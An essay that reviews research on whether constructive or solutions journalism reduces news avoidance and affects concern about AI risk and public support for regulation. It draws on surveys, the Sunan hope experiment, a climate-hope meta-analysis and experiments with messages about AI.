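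The Institute's figures for trust mix several measures, including trust in a single article, trust in journalism as a whole and suspicion that an article is hidden advertising. Some researchers who found a negative effect think audiences are so used to negative news that they distrust anything else, so trust should recover as constructive stories become more common. That is a reasonable guess, but the studies in the table can't confirm it, because reactions to a single unfamiliar article can't show how people would react once such articles were familiar. Suspicion of advertising could also be well founded, since readers of an upbeat account of an AI company's safety work have good reason to wonder where it came from.

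### Why people avoid the news

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, a survey of 48 markets, found that 42 per cent of people sometimes or often avoid the news, its lead author Jim Egan said in the first episode of *Our podcast* (2026) on the report. The figure was 29 per cent in 2017 and had reached 40 per cent by the previous year's survey. The Institute's director, Mitali Mukherjee, called avoidance "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour". The survey's count of avoiders may include people who still see a good deal of news and miss others who read almost none but don't think of themselves as avoiders.

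*Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* (2025) lists the effect on their mood (39 per cent) and feeling overwhelmed (31 per cent) among people's reasons for avoiding the news. Younger people are more likely than older ones to say they feel powerless about problems such as climate change and economic insecurity, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025). They are also more likely to say that the news has nothing to do with their lives, and people under 35 are much more likely to find it too hard to follow.

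In *News avoidance*, a report for the Constructive Institute, Jensen interviewed Danes who avoid some or all news. A 28-year-old project manager said she didn't need to hear about another bombing she could do nothing about. Andrea Søgård, a psychologist, said she advises clients with stress, anxiety or depression to avoid the news, and that most of them find it very helpful. She has largely avoided it herself for 25 years. Her one serious regret was that she didn't know where to find the information she needed to vote in an upcoming European election. For people like her clients, avoiding the news can be a sensible way to protect their health, and its main drawback is that it makes it harder to take part in public life.

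The effect a different kind of story could have depends on the type of news avoider. Researchers at the Reuters Institute distinguish selective avoiders, who skip certain topics or take breaks when the news becomes too much, from consistent avoiders, who have little interest in news at any time. Consistent avoiders were only about 3 per cent of respondents to the Institute's 2022 survey. Jensen describes a book by Benjamin Toff, Ruth Palmer and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who interviewed more than 100 consistent avoiders in Britain, Spain and the United States. They concluded that this group's avoidance depended mostly on identity, beliefs and the platforms people used, and only a little on the content of the news. People whose friends never discuss current affairs have little social reason to follow the news. Jensen thinks content matters even for this group, but the case is stronger for people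 who used to follow the news and stopped because of its content.

A solutions story about a response that works might help someone who finds the news depressing or feels powerless, but it will not help a reader who is tired of the amount of news unless it replaces another story. *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) found that 52 per cent of 3,560 American adults surveyed in December 2025 were worn out by the amount of news. Sixty per cent had at some point cut back on news overall, and 67 per cent had given up a particular source. Nearly half said that most of the news they came across was irrelevant to their lives.

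Difficulty is a particular problem for stories about alignment research. To report the evidence and limitations of a safety technique, a journalist has to explain what the technique does, what the test measured and why a good score may not carry over to real use. A careful solutions story on AI could well be harder to follow than a story about the danger, so readers who already find news too difficult might like it less.

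In an online poll of 2,000 Americans in March 2026 by Talker Research, a commercial polling company, 54 per cent said they were getting tired of hearing about AI, and 46 per cent said it was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape. But people hear about AI from advertisers, employers and social media as well as from journalists, and Talker Research did not separate these sources. Someone who is sick of AI features in every app might still want to know whether anyone can control the most capable systems. Talker Research did not ask about news of AI risk in particular, so an editor can't tell from the poll how many readers are skipping it.

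### Whether a better mood brings people back

The usual argument that solutions stories reduce news avoidance is that people avoid the news because it makes them feel bad, and solutions stories make readers feel better than problem stories do. The second claim has good experimental support. But experiments on mood end before readers can return to the news or avoid it, so they offer only indirect evidence about avoidance.

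The comparison also doesn't match the choice an avoider makes, which is between the news and something else, such as music or a walk. In Thier's experiment, most of the solutions stories left readers with more negative feelings than the space telescope story did, so a person who cared only about mood would still do better to skip the news. A selective avoider who has switched off the radio also won't find out that the next item was about something that works.

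*The Paradox of Negative News* proposes that people pay more attention to bad news at first and begin to avoid it as it accumulates. The researchers built a social media feed that tracked how people responded to real news. If they are right, negative stories could bring a website more clicks today while gradually driving its readers away. A newsroom that judges its coverage by daily traffic would notice the loss too late.

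*Tell Me Something Good* (McIntyre, 2020) comes closest to testing solutions stories over time. For two weeks, participants had access to a Google Assistant feature that read out summaries of constructive stories on request. Over that period, those who used it were more likely than those who didn't to become more positive about how they felt while consuming ordinary news.

This is encouraging, but the design leaves a lot of room for other explanations. According to VCU News' *‘Hey Google, tell me something good.’* (2018), the participants were Google employees who had volunteered, and McIntyre ran the test with Google Creative Lab, which was developing the feature. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the people who used the feature may already have differed from those who didn't. They might have been more inclined to enjoy it, or wanted a colleague's project to succeed.

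The study's results also don't clearly predict what people would do next. According to McIntyre's abstract, users felt more positive while following ordinary news, but according to the Constructive Institute's review, participants became more critical of its negativity. Both can be true, but feeling better might keep a person watching the evening bulletin, while impatience with its negativity might lead them to switch it off. The Institute lists the same study among those that found no effect on people's intentions to engage further with the topic or the news.

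There is almost no direct evidence on how solutions journalism affects news avoidance. The Constructive Institute's review has no category for later news use. Nobody has shown that people who get solutions stories for several months go on to read more news, about AI or anything else, than people who don't.

National figures can't show whether constructive journalism reduces news avoidance. Denmark is home to the Constructive Institute, yet Jensen reports that the share of Danes who sometimes or often avoid news rose by five percentage points to 23 per cent in 2024, and Egan reported another substantial rise in 2026. Egan thought news events at the time might explain the latest increase. If Danish newsrooms had never taken up constructive journalism, avoidance might have risen even more, or by the same amount.

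### A trial that would measure avoidance

To find out whether constructive coverage of AI risk reduces news avoidance, researchers would have to change the stories people receive for months and record what they read afterwards. A news app could recruit volunteers who agree to let researchers log their news use across all outlets. Without records from other outlets, researchers could mistake someone who switched to a rival app for someone who avoids the news. The volunteers should include many people who say they avoid the news, since loyal readers have little avoidance to reduce.

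The app would randomly assign each volunteer to one of three versions of its AI coverage for three months. The first would be its usual mix. The second would replace some of the problem stories with solutions stories that meet the four criteria. The third would replace those problem stories with heart-warming stories about AI, as a cheerful comparison. Each version would carry the same number of AI stories, so that fatigue from the quantity of news would not affect one group more than another.

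The main outcome would be how often people read news, and news about AI in particular, in the three months after the special coverage ends. Researchers could also ask them whether they avoid the news, to see how closely their answers match their reading. They should also test what people believe about the measures described in the stories. One reader might stop following AI because a story convinced them that the problem is solved, and another because the subject is depressing, but their reading logs would look the same.

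A trial like this needs thousands of people. Suppose half of those who received the usual mix still read about AI in a typical week. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent, and about 4,400 for a rise to 53 per cent. The Deseret News tests had far fewer people, but a large app could reach that many. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, analysed six months of story choices by roughly 25,000 users of the app SmartNews.

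The analysis would have to count everyone in the group the app assigned them to, even those who never opened an AI story. Dropping people who didn't read attentively was the mistake of the 2014 experiment. In a trial of news avoidance, it would remove the people the researchers wanted to learn about.

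## When hopeful coverage lowers concern or the demand for action

When a hopeful article about AI leaves a reader less worried, the reader may have misjudged the evidence or may have learned something true. To tell which, it helps to separate four beliefs that a story about a response can change:

- how serious the problem is
- whether anyone is responding to it
- whether the response is sufficient
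- whether more must be done, and by whom

Suppose a newspaper reports that a river town has built a flood wall. One reader may learn that the wall exists without changing their view of the flood risk. Another may conclude that the wall is enough and that the town can stop spending money on flood protection. If the wall protects only half of the houses, the second reader is right that the town has responded but wrong to conclude that it needs to do no more.

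Readers have grounded hope when all four beliefs fit the evidence. In the river town, they would know that the wall works where it stands, that half of the houses still flood, and that the town could extend it. Reassurance starts with a mistaken belief about sufficiency, when readers think the response achieves more than the evidence shows. That mistake can then distort the other beliefs, because someone who thinks the wall protects everybody has little reason to keep worrying or ask for more.

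A fall in concern is an error only when it is larger than the evidence justifies. If a flood wall surrounds a whole town and has held through several record floods, residents ought to worry less. A survey could find the same fall in concern in a town with half a wall, so the fall alone can't show whether the coverage misled anyone.

The demand for action can also weaken in two ways. Some readers become complacent because they think someone has largely dealt with the problem. Others still see a problem but no longer think it is the government's job to solve it. A survey question about concern would identify the complacent readers but might miss the others.

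Reporters who cover solutions generally say they want to inspire grounded hope. The 25 environmental journalists interviewed for *Equipping Audiences Without Silver Bullets* wanted to improve people's understanding of climate change as a problem while also inspiring hope, but this doesn't mean that readers take away both.

### A hopeful man facing deportation

In *The power and pitfalls of constructive journalism*, Livio, Tukachinsky Forster and colleagues (2026) warn about hopeful coverage. They gave 1,011 people in Israel an invented news story about Sunan, a Thai migrant worker who had been hurt at work. His employer's neglect had left him without medical insurance, and he faced financial trouble and deportation.

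Some participants read a version of the story in which Sunan was hopeful. Its headline was "Exploited, Injured, But Not Losing Hope While Waiting for Deportation", and at the end he said he believed that justice would prevail. In another version he was desperate and saw no justice at all, and a neutral version left out his feelings. The researchers also varied the help described in the story and controlled for this in their analysis. Participants then rated their own feelings, how much they identified with Sunan and how good the story was as journalism, all on seven-point scales.

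| Average rating | Hopeful Sunan | Desperate Sunan | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 2.18 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Negative feelings | 4.34 | 4.64 | 4.58 |
| Identification with Sunan | 5.04 | 5.29 | 5.17 |
| Quality of the story | 5.10 | 5.30 | 5.31 |

Readers of the hopeful version felt a little better than readers of the desperate version, but they identified less with Sunan and rated the quality of the journalism lower. Feelings and quality ratings were almost the same for the desperate and neutral versions, so the differences in those two measures came from adding hope rather than despair.

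Participants also rated how responsible the government was for creating and solving the problem, and whether it should do more for foreign workers. True-or-false questions tested what they had learned about foreign workers' conditions. Livio and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the story's effect passed through the four ratings in the table. Compared with the desperate version, the hopeful one lowered the government's perceived responsibility by 0.08 points through quality, 0.06 through identification, 0.04 through positive feelings and 0.03 through negative feelings, a total of 0.21 points out of seven. The reductions in support for policy change also total 0.21 points.

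Readers of the hopeful version also gained less information, but only through their positive feelings and only by 0.02 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.66, which is negligible for a single reader. Two earlier experiments that Livio and colleagues cite found partly similar results. Adults recalled facts better from a negative story than from a constructive one, especially when the story was about the housing market, which affected them personally. Children remembered general facts about a tsunami better from a negative story, but remembered specific positive details better from a constructive one.

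The results for willingness to act were mixed. People who felt good and people who felt bad were both more willing to sign a petition or give money. The hopeful version improved readers' mood, which raised their willingness to act by increasing good feelings but also lowered it by reducing bad ones.

Livio and colleagues estimated that the hopeful story indirectly led readers to hold the government less responsible and to support policy change less, though their abstract reads as if these were direct effects. As is usual with mediation analysis, the cause could run the other way. Someone who already blamed the government might have rated an article about a mistreated worker as better journalism for that reason. The study also used one story in one country, at a time when trust in government and migration were both divisive subjects there.

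Even so, the experiment has an advantage over most tests of solutions stories. The researchers tried to make the hopeful and desperate versions differ only in Sunan's feelings. His optimism is almost no evidence about whether the government should protect migrant workers, so if it changed readers' minds about that, it did so without giving them a reason. In an ordinary comparison between a problem story and a solutions story, only readers of the solutions story learn about a response to the problem. That information justifies some change in their beliefs, and the experimenter has to work out how much.

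Livio and colleagues suggest that a hopeful man seems more capable of coping, so readers see less need for someone else to step in. They also suggest people in a good mood feel safe and read less carefully. Both explanations would apply well beyond migrant workers.

### Whether a hopeful character makes a solutions story

The hope in Sunan's story comes from his faith in justice and in other people, whereas the Solutions Journalism Network's criteria call for evidence of how well a response works. Mack and colleagues propose a definition of constructive journalism that consists of balance, matter-of-factness and a focus on solutions, and a character's hope is none of these. Livio and colleagues count the story as constructive because constructive journalism borrows from positive psychology, in which hope is a central part of resilience. They present their experiment as a test of hope, as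 one element of the approach.

An earlier experiment, published by Schäfer and others in 2024, shows how much the definition can matter. Its constructive article differed from its negative one in three ways: the emotions, whether the problem had a solution, and whether people coped with it well. Readers felt better and judged the constructive article to be better journalism, the opposite of what Livio and colleagues found. They also showed no sign of thinking about it less, though the experiment relied on their own reports of how thoroughly they had read. The solution may have given those readers a reason to respect the article that Sunan's optimism did not provide.

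The Israeli result therefore can't show that solutions stories weaken the demand for action. It is still relevant to how reporters write these stories, because they often build them around a person. An article about an AI safety technique might open with a cheerful researcher who is sure that colleagues will work things out. The researcher's confidence could affect readers as Sunan's did, even if the rest of the article meets all four criteria.

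### What hope does for action on climate change

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether hope helps people face a problem and work on it or simply makes them feel better about it, which takes away the urgency. Sceptics call the second possibility "hopium", a blend of hope and opium.

The broadest evidence comes from *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools 46 studies from 38 publications. Its outcome was engagement, which covered action on climate change, intentions to act, support for climate policy and interest in learning more. It separated studies that asked people how hopeful they were from experiments that tried to make people more hopeful.

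On average, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged. The correlation was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in hope accounted for about 3 per cent of the differences in engagement. But this average combines people who were hopeful about very different things.

| What people felt hopeful about | Number of studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
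| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | 0.26 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change being a minor problem, or one that would solve itself | 5 | −0.40 |

Geiger and colleagues call the hope in the bottom row denial hope. It correlates with lower engagement about as strongly as hope about taking action correlates with higher engagement. If a survey's only question is "How hopeful are you about climate change?", people with either kind of hope end up in the same category, and the same would happen with a question about AI. Of the four beliefs, denial hope involves the ones about how serious the problem is and whether more action is needed. Reassurance could produce something similar, but these correlations can't show that news stories turn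 one kind of hope into the other, because people who never thought climate change was serious have no reason to engage with it, whatever they read.

The experiments are more useful for judging the effect of a message. Across all of them, hopeful messages and activities raised engagement by 0.08 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The most common type of message tried to build collective efficacy, the belief that society can deal with climate change, for example by describing new policies, solar panels or climate marches. These messages are the closest in the meta-analysis to a typical solutions story, and twelve tests of them gave an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person who saw such a message would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person who saw the comparison message about 51 times in 100.

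Other approaches looked better, but there was little evidence for them. Messages about what the reader could personally do raised engagement by 0.18 in two tests, a result just short of statistical significance. Engagement rose by 0.49 after two longer activities, a training programme and a computer simulation. But those studies had no control groups and only compared participants before and after, so part of the gain could have other causes.

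Messages telling people that environmental conditions could stay as they are if the world acted on climate change may have lowered engagement by almost 0.2 standard deviations. But the comparison message described the severe harm that would follow if the world didn't act, so the difference might only show that warnings motivate people.

Geiger and colleagues doubt that hope itself increases engagement. If it did, the messages that raised hope the most should also have raised engagement the most. That pattern appeared at first, but it depended on a single study. Without that study, the relationship disappeared and was even slightly negative. They suggest instead that some messages make people feel capable of acting, and that this sense of efficacy separately raises both hope and engagement, without hope causing the engagement. In one earlier study they cite, the link between hope and climate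 engagement vanished or reversed once the researchers took efficacy into account.

However, the messages raised hope by only 0.31 standard deviations on average. By their rough calculation from the usual correlation between hope and engagement, that should raise engagement by about 0.06, close to the 0.08 they found. The small effect on engagement might therefore only mean that it is hard to make people much more hopeful with a short text.

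The result is mildly encouraging for an editor worried about complacency, since the most common hopeful messages did not measurably reduce people's willingness to act. But Geiger and colleagues excluded beliefs about climate change from their outcomes, so a message could have made people think the problem was less serious without affecting the result. This seems to have happened in a 2016 experiment by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding. People who read an optimistic message about climate change saw less risk and felt less distress than people who read a pessimistic one, and these reactions were associated with less motivation to reduce the problem. Effects also varied widely around the average. Geiger and colleagues estimate that the effect of a new hopeful message or activity could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.31 standard deviations to a gain of 0.48.

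### Solutions stories that left concern intact

Experiments with solutions stories give less reason to worry about complacency. In the most relevant one, which Thier published in Science Communication in September 2025, readers found climate change slightly more threatening after a solutions story than after a problem story. The difference was 0.17 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation, according to the dissertation in which Thier reported the experiment two years earlier. Readers of the wildfire story with a government-led response felt better than readers of the wildfire problem story and yet found climate change more threatening, so a better mood doesn't have to mean less concern.

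Thier also compared the climate stories with the article on the space telescope. Three of the four solutions stories left readers more supportive of climate policy than the telescope article did, by 0.34 to 0.45 points out of seven, while neither problem story had a clear effect. But when Thier compared the solutions and problem stories directly, the difference in policy support was too small to distinguish from zero, and only about 50 people read each story. It is therefore safer to conclude that the solutions stories didn't reduce support than that they build a demand for action and problem stories don't.

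None of the six climate stories changed how threatening people found climate change compared with the telescope article. Most participants were liberal and already rated the threat highly, and a single article is unlikely to change a view someone has held for years. On a newer subject such as AI risk, where fewer readers have settled views, one article might raise or lower concern more.

An earlier experiment by Thier and Lin, on adapting to climate change, also found no sign of harm. According to the University of Maryland's *New Student Research on How News Affects Support for Climate Adaptation*, the 348 American students who took part tended to feel more in control if they read solutions stories, and those who felt more in control were more supportive of collective action. Hope and anxiety about the environment were both associated with this support, which suggests that a reader can feel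 both without one cancelling the other.

Maduneme writes that the solutions stories in the Oregon dissertation did not make the problem seem less important to readers. But the animal-waste study is a weak test of complacency, because its only question on importance was about environmental issues in general and was used to show which readers responded most.

Maduneme and Alex Segrè Cohen tested a story about flooding in a Connecticut community on more than 400 Americans, half of whom also read about the success of a new flood control system. *Solutions Journalism Stories Boost Pro-Environmental Behavioral Intentions Through Positive Affect and Collective Efficacy Beliefs* reports that the solutions version increased intentions to act by improving readers' mood and strengthening their belief in collective efficacy. But *Solutions journalism can spur climate action, UO study finds* (Okahata,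 2025) reports that it led to inaction in some cases. Maduneme and Segrè Cohen suggest a "complacency effect", in which people read that someone has fixed something and conclude that the problem is over.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Someone who reads that a flood control system works may decide not to donate to an environmental organisation because the story reassured them that climate change is under control. Or they may reasonably decide that this community no longer needs their money. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to ask readers what they believe about floods elsewhere.

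### What could reconcile the findings

The studies may disagree less than they appear to. The effects are small, the studies measure different things, and if the true average effect were near zero, some results would be positive and others negative. But three features of the stories could also explain why hope sometimes weakens the demand for action.

The most obvious way to keep readers of hopeful coverage concerned is to report the limitations of the response it describes. A reader who learns what a response fails to do has a reason to think more is needed, however cheerful the rest of the article is. Describing the remaining danger could have the same effect. One experiment in the meta-analysis combined a warning about the harm from climate change with information about how people could prevent it. This increased engagement more than the other combinations the researchers tried, even though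 pairing the same information with a positive outlook made people more hopeful. The result also fits Witte's model of how people react to frightening messages.

In Karen McIntyre's 2019 experiment, as Thier recounts it, people who read about an ineffective solution felt no better than people who read about no solution. A newsroom that judged its AI coverage by readers' mood would therefore have an incentive to play down the limitations and failures of the solutions it covered.

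Who appears in a story could affect whom readers hold responsible. Livio and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which readers of an inspiring story about people helping each other placed more responsibility on individuals than readers of a story about the government's duties did. The hopeful version of Sunan's story emphasised his own resilience, whereas Thier's solutions stories showed governments or businesses at work, which gave readers an example of an institution that could do more. If this explanation is right, a story that shows only a company's own researchers making its AI models safer could lead readers to see safety as the company's responsibility, even if they remain worried.

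Readers may also need to know what could happen next. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a message about personal action told people that a government agency was likely to consider citizens' comments when deciding how much to do about climate change. Such a message identifies a pending decision and a way to influence it. A list of failures alone might leave people thinking that nothing works. Maduneme told Okahata that good solutions journalism "always leaves room for more action", and the two researchers advise reporters to make stories personally and locally relevant to readers.

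Asking readers to support a bill would be advocacy, but a reporter can give them the information they need to act for or against it. For example, the reporter can write that a parliament will vote on the bill in March and explain what it would change and why its opponents object.

No experiment has properly tested these explanations. The experiments above changed several things at once or changed only the emotion. None removed just the limitations or just the next step from a solutions story.

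### One response written three ways

An invented example shows how the same facts could lead readers to different beliefs. Suppose a government laboratory tests new AI models to find out whether they would help an amateur make a biological weapon. In its first year it tests 12 of the 20 models that companies release. Five of the 12 give dangerous answers, and the companies fix four of those before release. The laboratory sees only the models that companies choose to submit, and it has no power to stop a release. A reporter could begin with its director:

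> Every morning Maya Lind, the director of the government's testing laboratory, tries to talk an AI model into helping her build a biological weapon. The work is grim, but she is optimistic. "There are brilliant people working on this," she says. "We'll get there."

A reader learns that a response exists and that the problem is serious enough to need one. There is nothing here about whether the response is sufficient, so the reader has only Lind's confidence to go on. Sunan's story suggests that this could weaken the demand for government action, though the effect might differ here because Lind works for the government. A second reporter might write about the results:

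> A government laboratory is catching dangerous AI models before they reach the public. In its first year it found five that gave useful answers about biological weapons, and companies fixed four of them before release.

This has evidence, and the figures are correct. It is also the version most likely to reassure. Someone who reads it could easily assume that the laboratory tests every model and can hold back the ones that fail. In fact, nine of the 20 models went on sale either untested or with a known fault. The reader's mistake would be about sufficiency, and the likely consequence is a belief that little more needs doing. With the limitations and the next decision added, the story might read:

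> Companies fixed four AI models last year after a government laboratory found that they gave useful answers about biological weapons. A fifth model went on sale unchanged, because the laboratory cannot block a release. Eight others went on sale untested, because companies decide which models to submit. A bill would make testing compulsory and let the laboratory stop a launch. Companies object that delays would help foreign rivals. A parliamentary committee votes on the bill in March.

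This version gives readers reason to believe that testing can find faults that companies then fix, that the current arrangement leaves large gaps, and that parliament could close some of them. It will probably leave readers less cheerful than the other two versions. Some people who dislike regulation may respond to the bill by doubting the danger, and others may support it without asking how many dangerous models the tests would miss. But concern could also fall for a good reason, because someone who had assumed that nobody checks AI models before release would learn that they had less to worry about than they thought.

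## What experiments with messages about AI have found

The experiments on hope so far have used stories about climate change, cancer, poverty and a migrant worker. Researchers have also tested messages about AI, but most of those studies varied how alarming or flattering the message was about the technology. Hardly anyone has tested news about an attempt to make AI safer.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI risk

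The closest test is a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford by Johanna Roniger, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of four groups. A control group read no article on AI risk. The other three groups read different articles, all of which said that AI seems to be advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fear version covered only these risks. The hope version also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported their emotions, rated the risk and answered questions about policy.

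All three articles raised the perceived risk, the fear version most and the hope version least. In the fear group, 9 per cent gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third as large as in the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which may have limited its effect.

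Readers of the hope article worried less than readers of the fear article but more than people who had read nothing, probably because people who read about efforts to reduce a danger also learn about the danger. An editor who adds such an article to a paper that rarely covers AI risk will therefore probably raise readers' concern, but running it in place of an alarming article may lower their concern.

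Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three groups supported this more than the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. Their effects may still have differed, because with about 300 people in each group, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one.

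The hope article succeeded even though it frightened its readers less, and people who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation. Roniger's explanation is that its readers were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible. Feelings of hope did not seem to be the reason. Readers apparently want a regulator both when the danger frightens them and when they think a regulator could do something about it, so the fear and hope articles could produce similar levels of support for different reasons. This fits Witte's model of how people react to frightening messages.

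The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development, where the fear article raised support the most and feelings of hope lowered it. This is the most direct evidence that hope can weaken the demand for action on AI, though it concerns only one measure. A reader who thinks safety researchers are making progress has less reason to want a pause, but Roniger did not test what participants believed about that progress. Whether such a reader is right depends on how much progress the researchers have made.

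The fear and hope articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. People who felt more fear or more hope tended to report stronger intentions.

Roniger asks readers to treat these results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, she had one summer to do it, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. She wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but she agreed in replies to comments on her results that they differed in more than emotion. She used participants' reported emotions to separate the effect of feeling from the effect of content. This is again mediation analysis, and someone who already favoured a pause might have found any article on AI risk more frightening. She also used only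 one article of each kind, so a memorable example in one could have produced a difference that looks like the effect of hope.

In the same replies, Roniger mentioned that Republicans perceived more risk from AI than others did but were less supportive of regulating it. If so, people can be more concerned about AI without wanting more government action, even when they have read nothing hopeful. These Republicans seem to have accepted the risk despite disliking regulation, whereas solution aversion would lead one to expect them to play it down.

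### Good news about the technology

Several other experiments used cheerful articles about what AI can do for people. A report that a chatbot answers patients' questions well may give readers a reason to use chatbots, but not to think that anyone can control a much more capable system. These experiments can help show whether a positive tone lowers demand for rules, but not how people respond to evidence about a safety measure.

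Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, analysed answers from 2,142 Americans, most of whom had read a short text about AI and the environment. The positive text reported an estimate that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050. The negative text reported that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

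The positive text made people more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text made them less optimistic by 29.4. The effects on policy views were much smaller. Agreement that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation rose 5.4 points after the negative text and fell 4.2 after the positive one, compared with an average of about 42 in the control group.

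In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, support for regulation was 4.2 points lower among people who read a positive text about AI. This difference was not statistically significant, even in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction (p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract says that positive messages led to lower support. Half of those who read the positive text saw it attributed to a news article and half to a scientific study. Only the news version reduced support significantly, by 6.0 points (p = 0.034), and that result would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The source made almost no difference to anything else in the experiment, so chance is a likely explanation for the gap between the two versions.

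Even if the fall is real, it isn't obviously a mistake, since someone who learns that AI saves energy has some reason to want less environmental regulation of AI companies. But the text covered savings in buildings and left out the electricity that data centres use, which is what such regulation would probably address. The positive text also made people more interested in paying for a chatbot, although chatbots have little to do with heating and cooling buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may group very different technologies together as "AI". If readers do the same with safety research, news of one successful technique could improve their opinion of AI safety as a whole.

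People who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about four or five points on average. A short article may show people how much they don't know about a subject rather than make them think they understand it.

A larger American survey in May 2024 found no sign that good news about AI reduces support for regulation. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, work, public safety and education, another read one on its dangers in the same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the positive article improved people's expectations of AI by 0.40 points but did not change how important they thought federal regulation was. The negative article worsened expectations by 0.80 points and raised the importance people gave to regulation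 by 0.21.

In both American experiments, bad news about AI increased support for regulation, while good news reduced it slightly or not at all. Editors therefore have more reason to expect alarming coverage of AI to build that support than to fear that cheerful coverage will eliminate it.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany that compared articles presenting AI as progress with articles presenting it as a risk. In the first, 862 people read about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Readers of the progress version trusted AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, when the article described the chatbot in neutral language, but the difference almost disappeared when it described the chatbot as warm or as precise. In the second, 868 people read about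 AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The tone of the article had no direct effect on their trust in the chatbot, though the progress version seemed to make them less afraid and thereby raise their trust by about 0.05 points.

Feelings of hope did not explain the results in either experiment, though Silva Luna and colleagues warn that their samples may have been too small to detect weak indirect effects. They also had no article with a neutral view of AI, so the difference in trust could come from the progress version raising trust or the risk version lowering it. They did not measure views on regulation.

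The tone of an article about technology seems to have its largest effect on how people feel about the article itself. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with newspaper articles about factory robots that work alongside people. Readers evaluated the positive articles more favourably than the negative ones, especially in their emotional reactions, which resembles the findings on solutions stories and mood.

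### What alarming messages do

Solutions stories about AI would mostly replace stories about problems, so it matters how problem stories affect readers. Critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

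Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. This drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

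Readers can worry about two things at once, but newsrooms have limited staff and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against one worry distracting individual readers from another, but don't settle whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted.

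Hoes and Gilardi also collected data more relevant to hope. Some participants saw only headlines about AI's benefits, and the second experiment measured support for AI governance. Their article focuses on distraction and doesn't discuss whether the good news changed that support, but the data are public, so another researcher could check.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

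Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their ranking can't establish that because the study had no control group. Even the lowest-ranked message could make people more willing to act than no message at all. Roniger's fear article was about catastrophe, and it increased people's intention to read and talk about the risks. The ranking is better evidence about which of several slogans a campaign should use.

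A popular theme also may not lead people to demand government action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Other researchers measured opinions before and after a message. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. An experiment that compared a problem story about a victim with a solutions story about a researcher would therefore test the effect of vividness as well as the effect of reporting a response to the problem.

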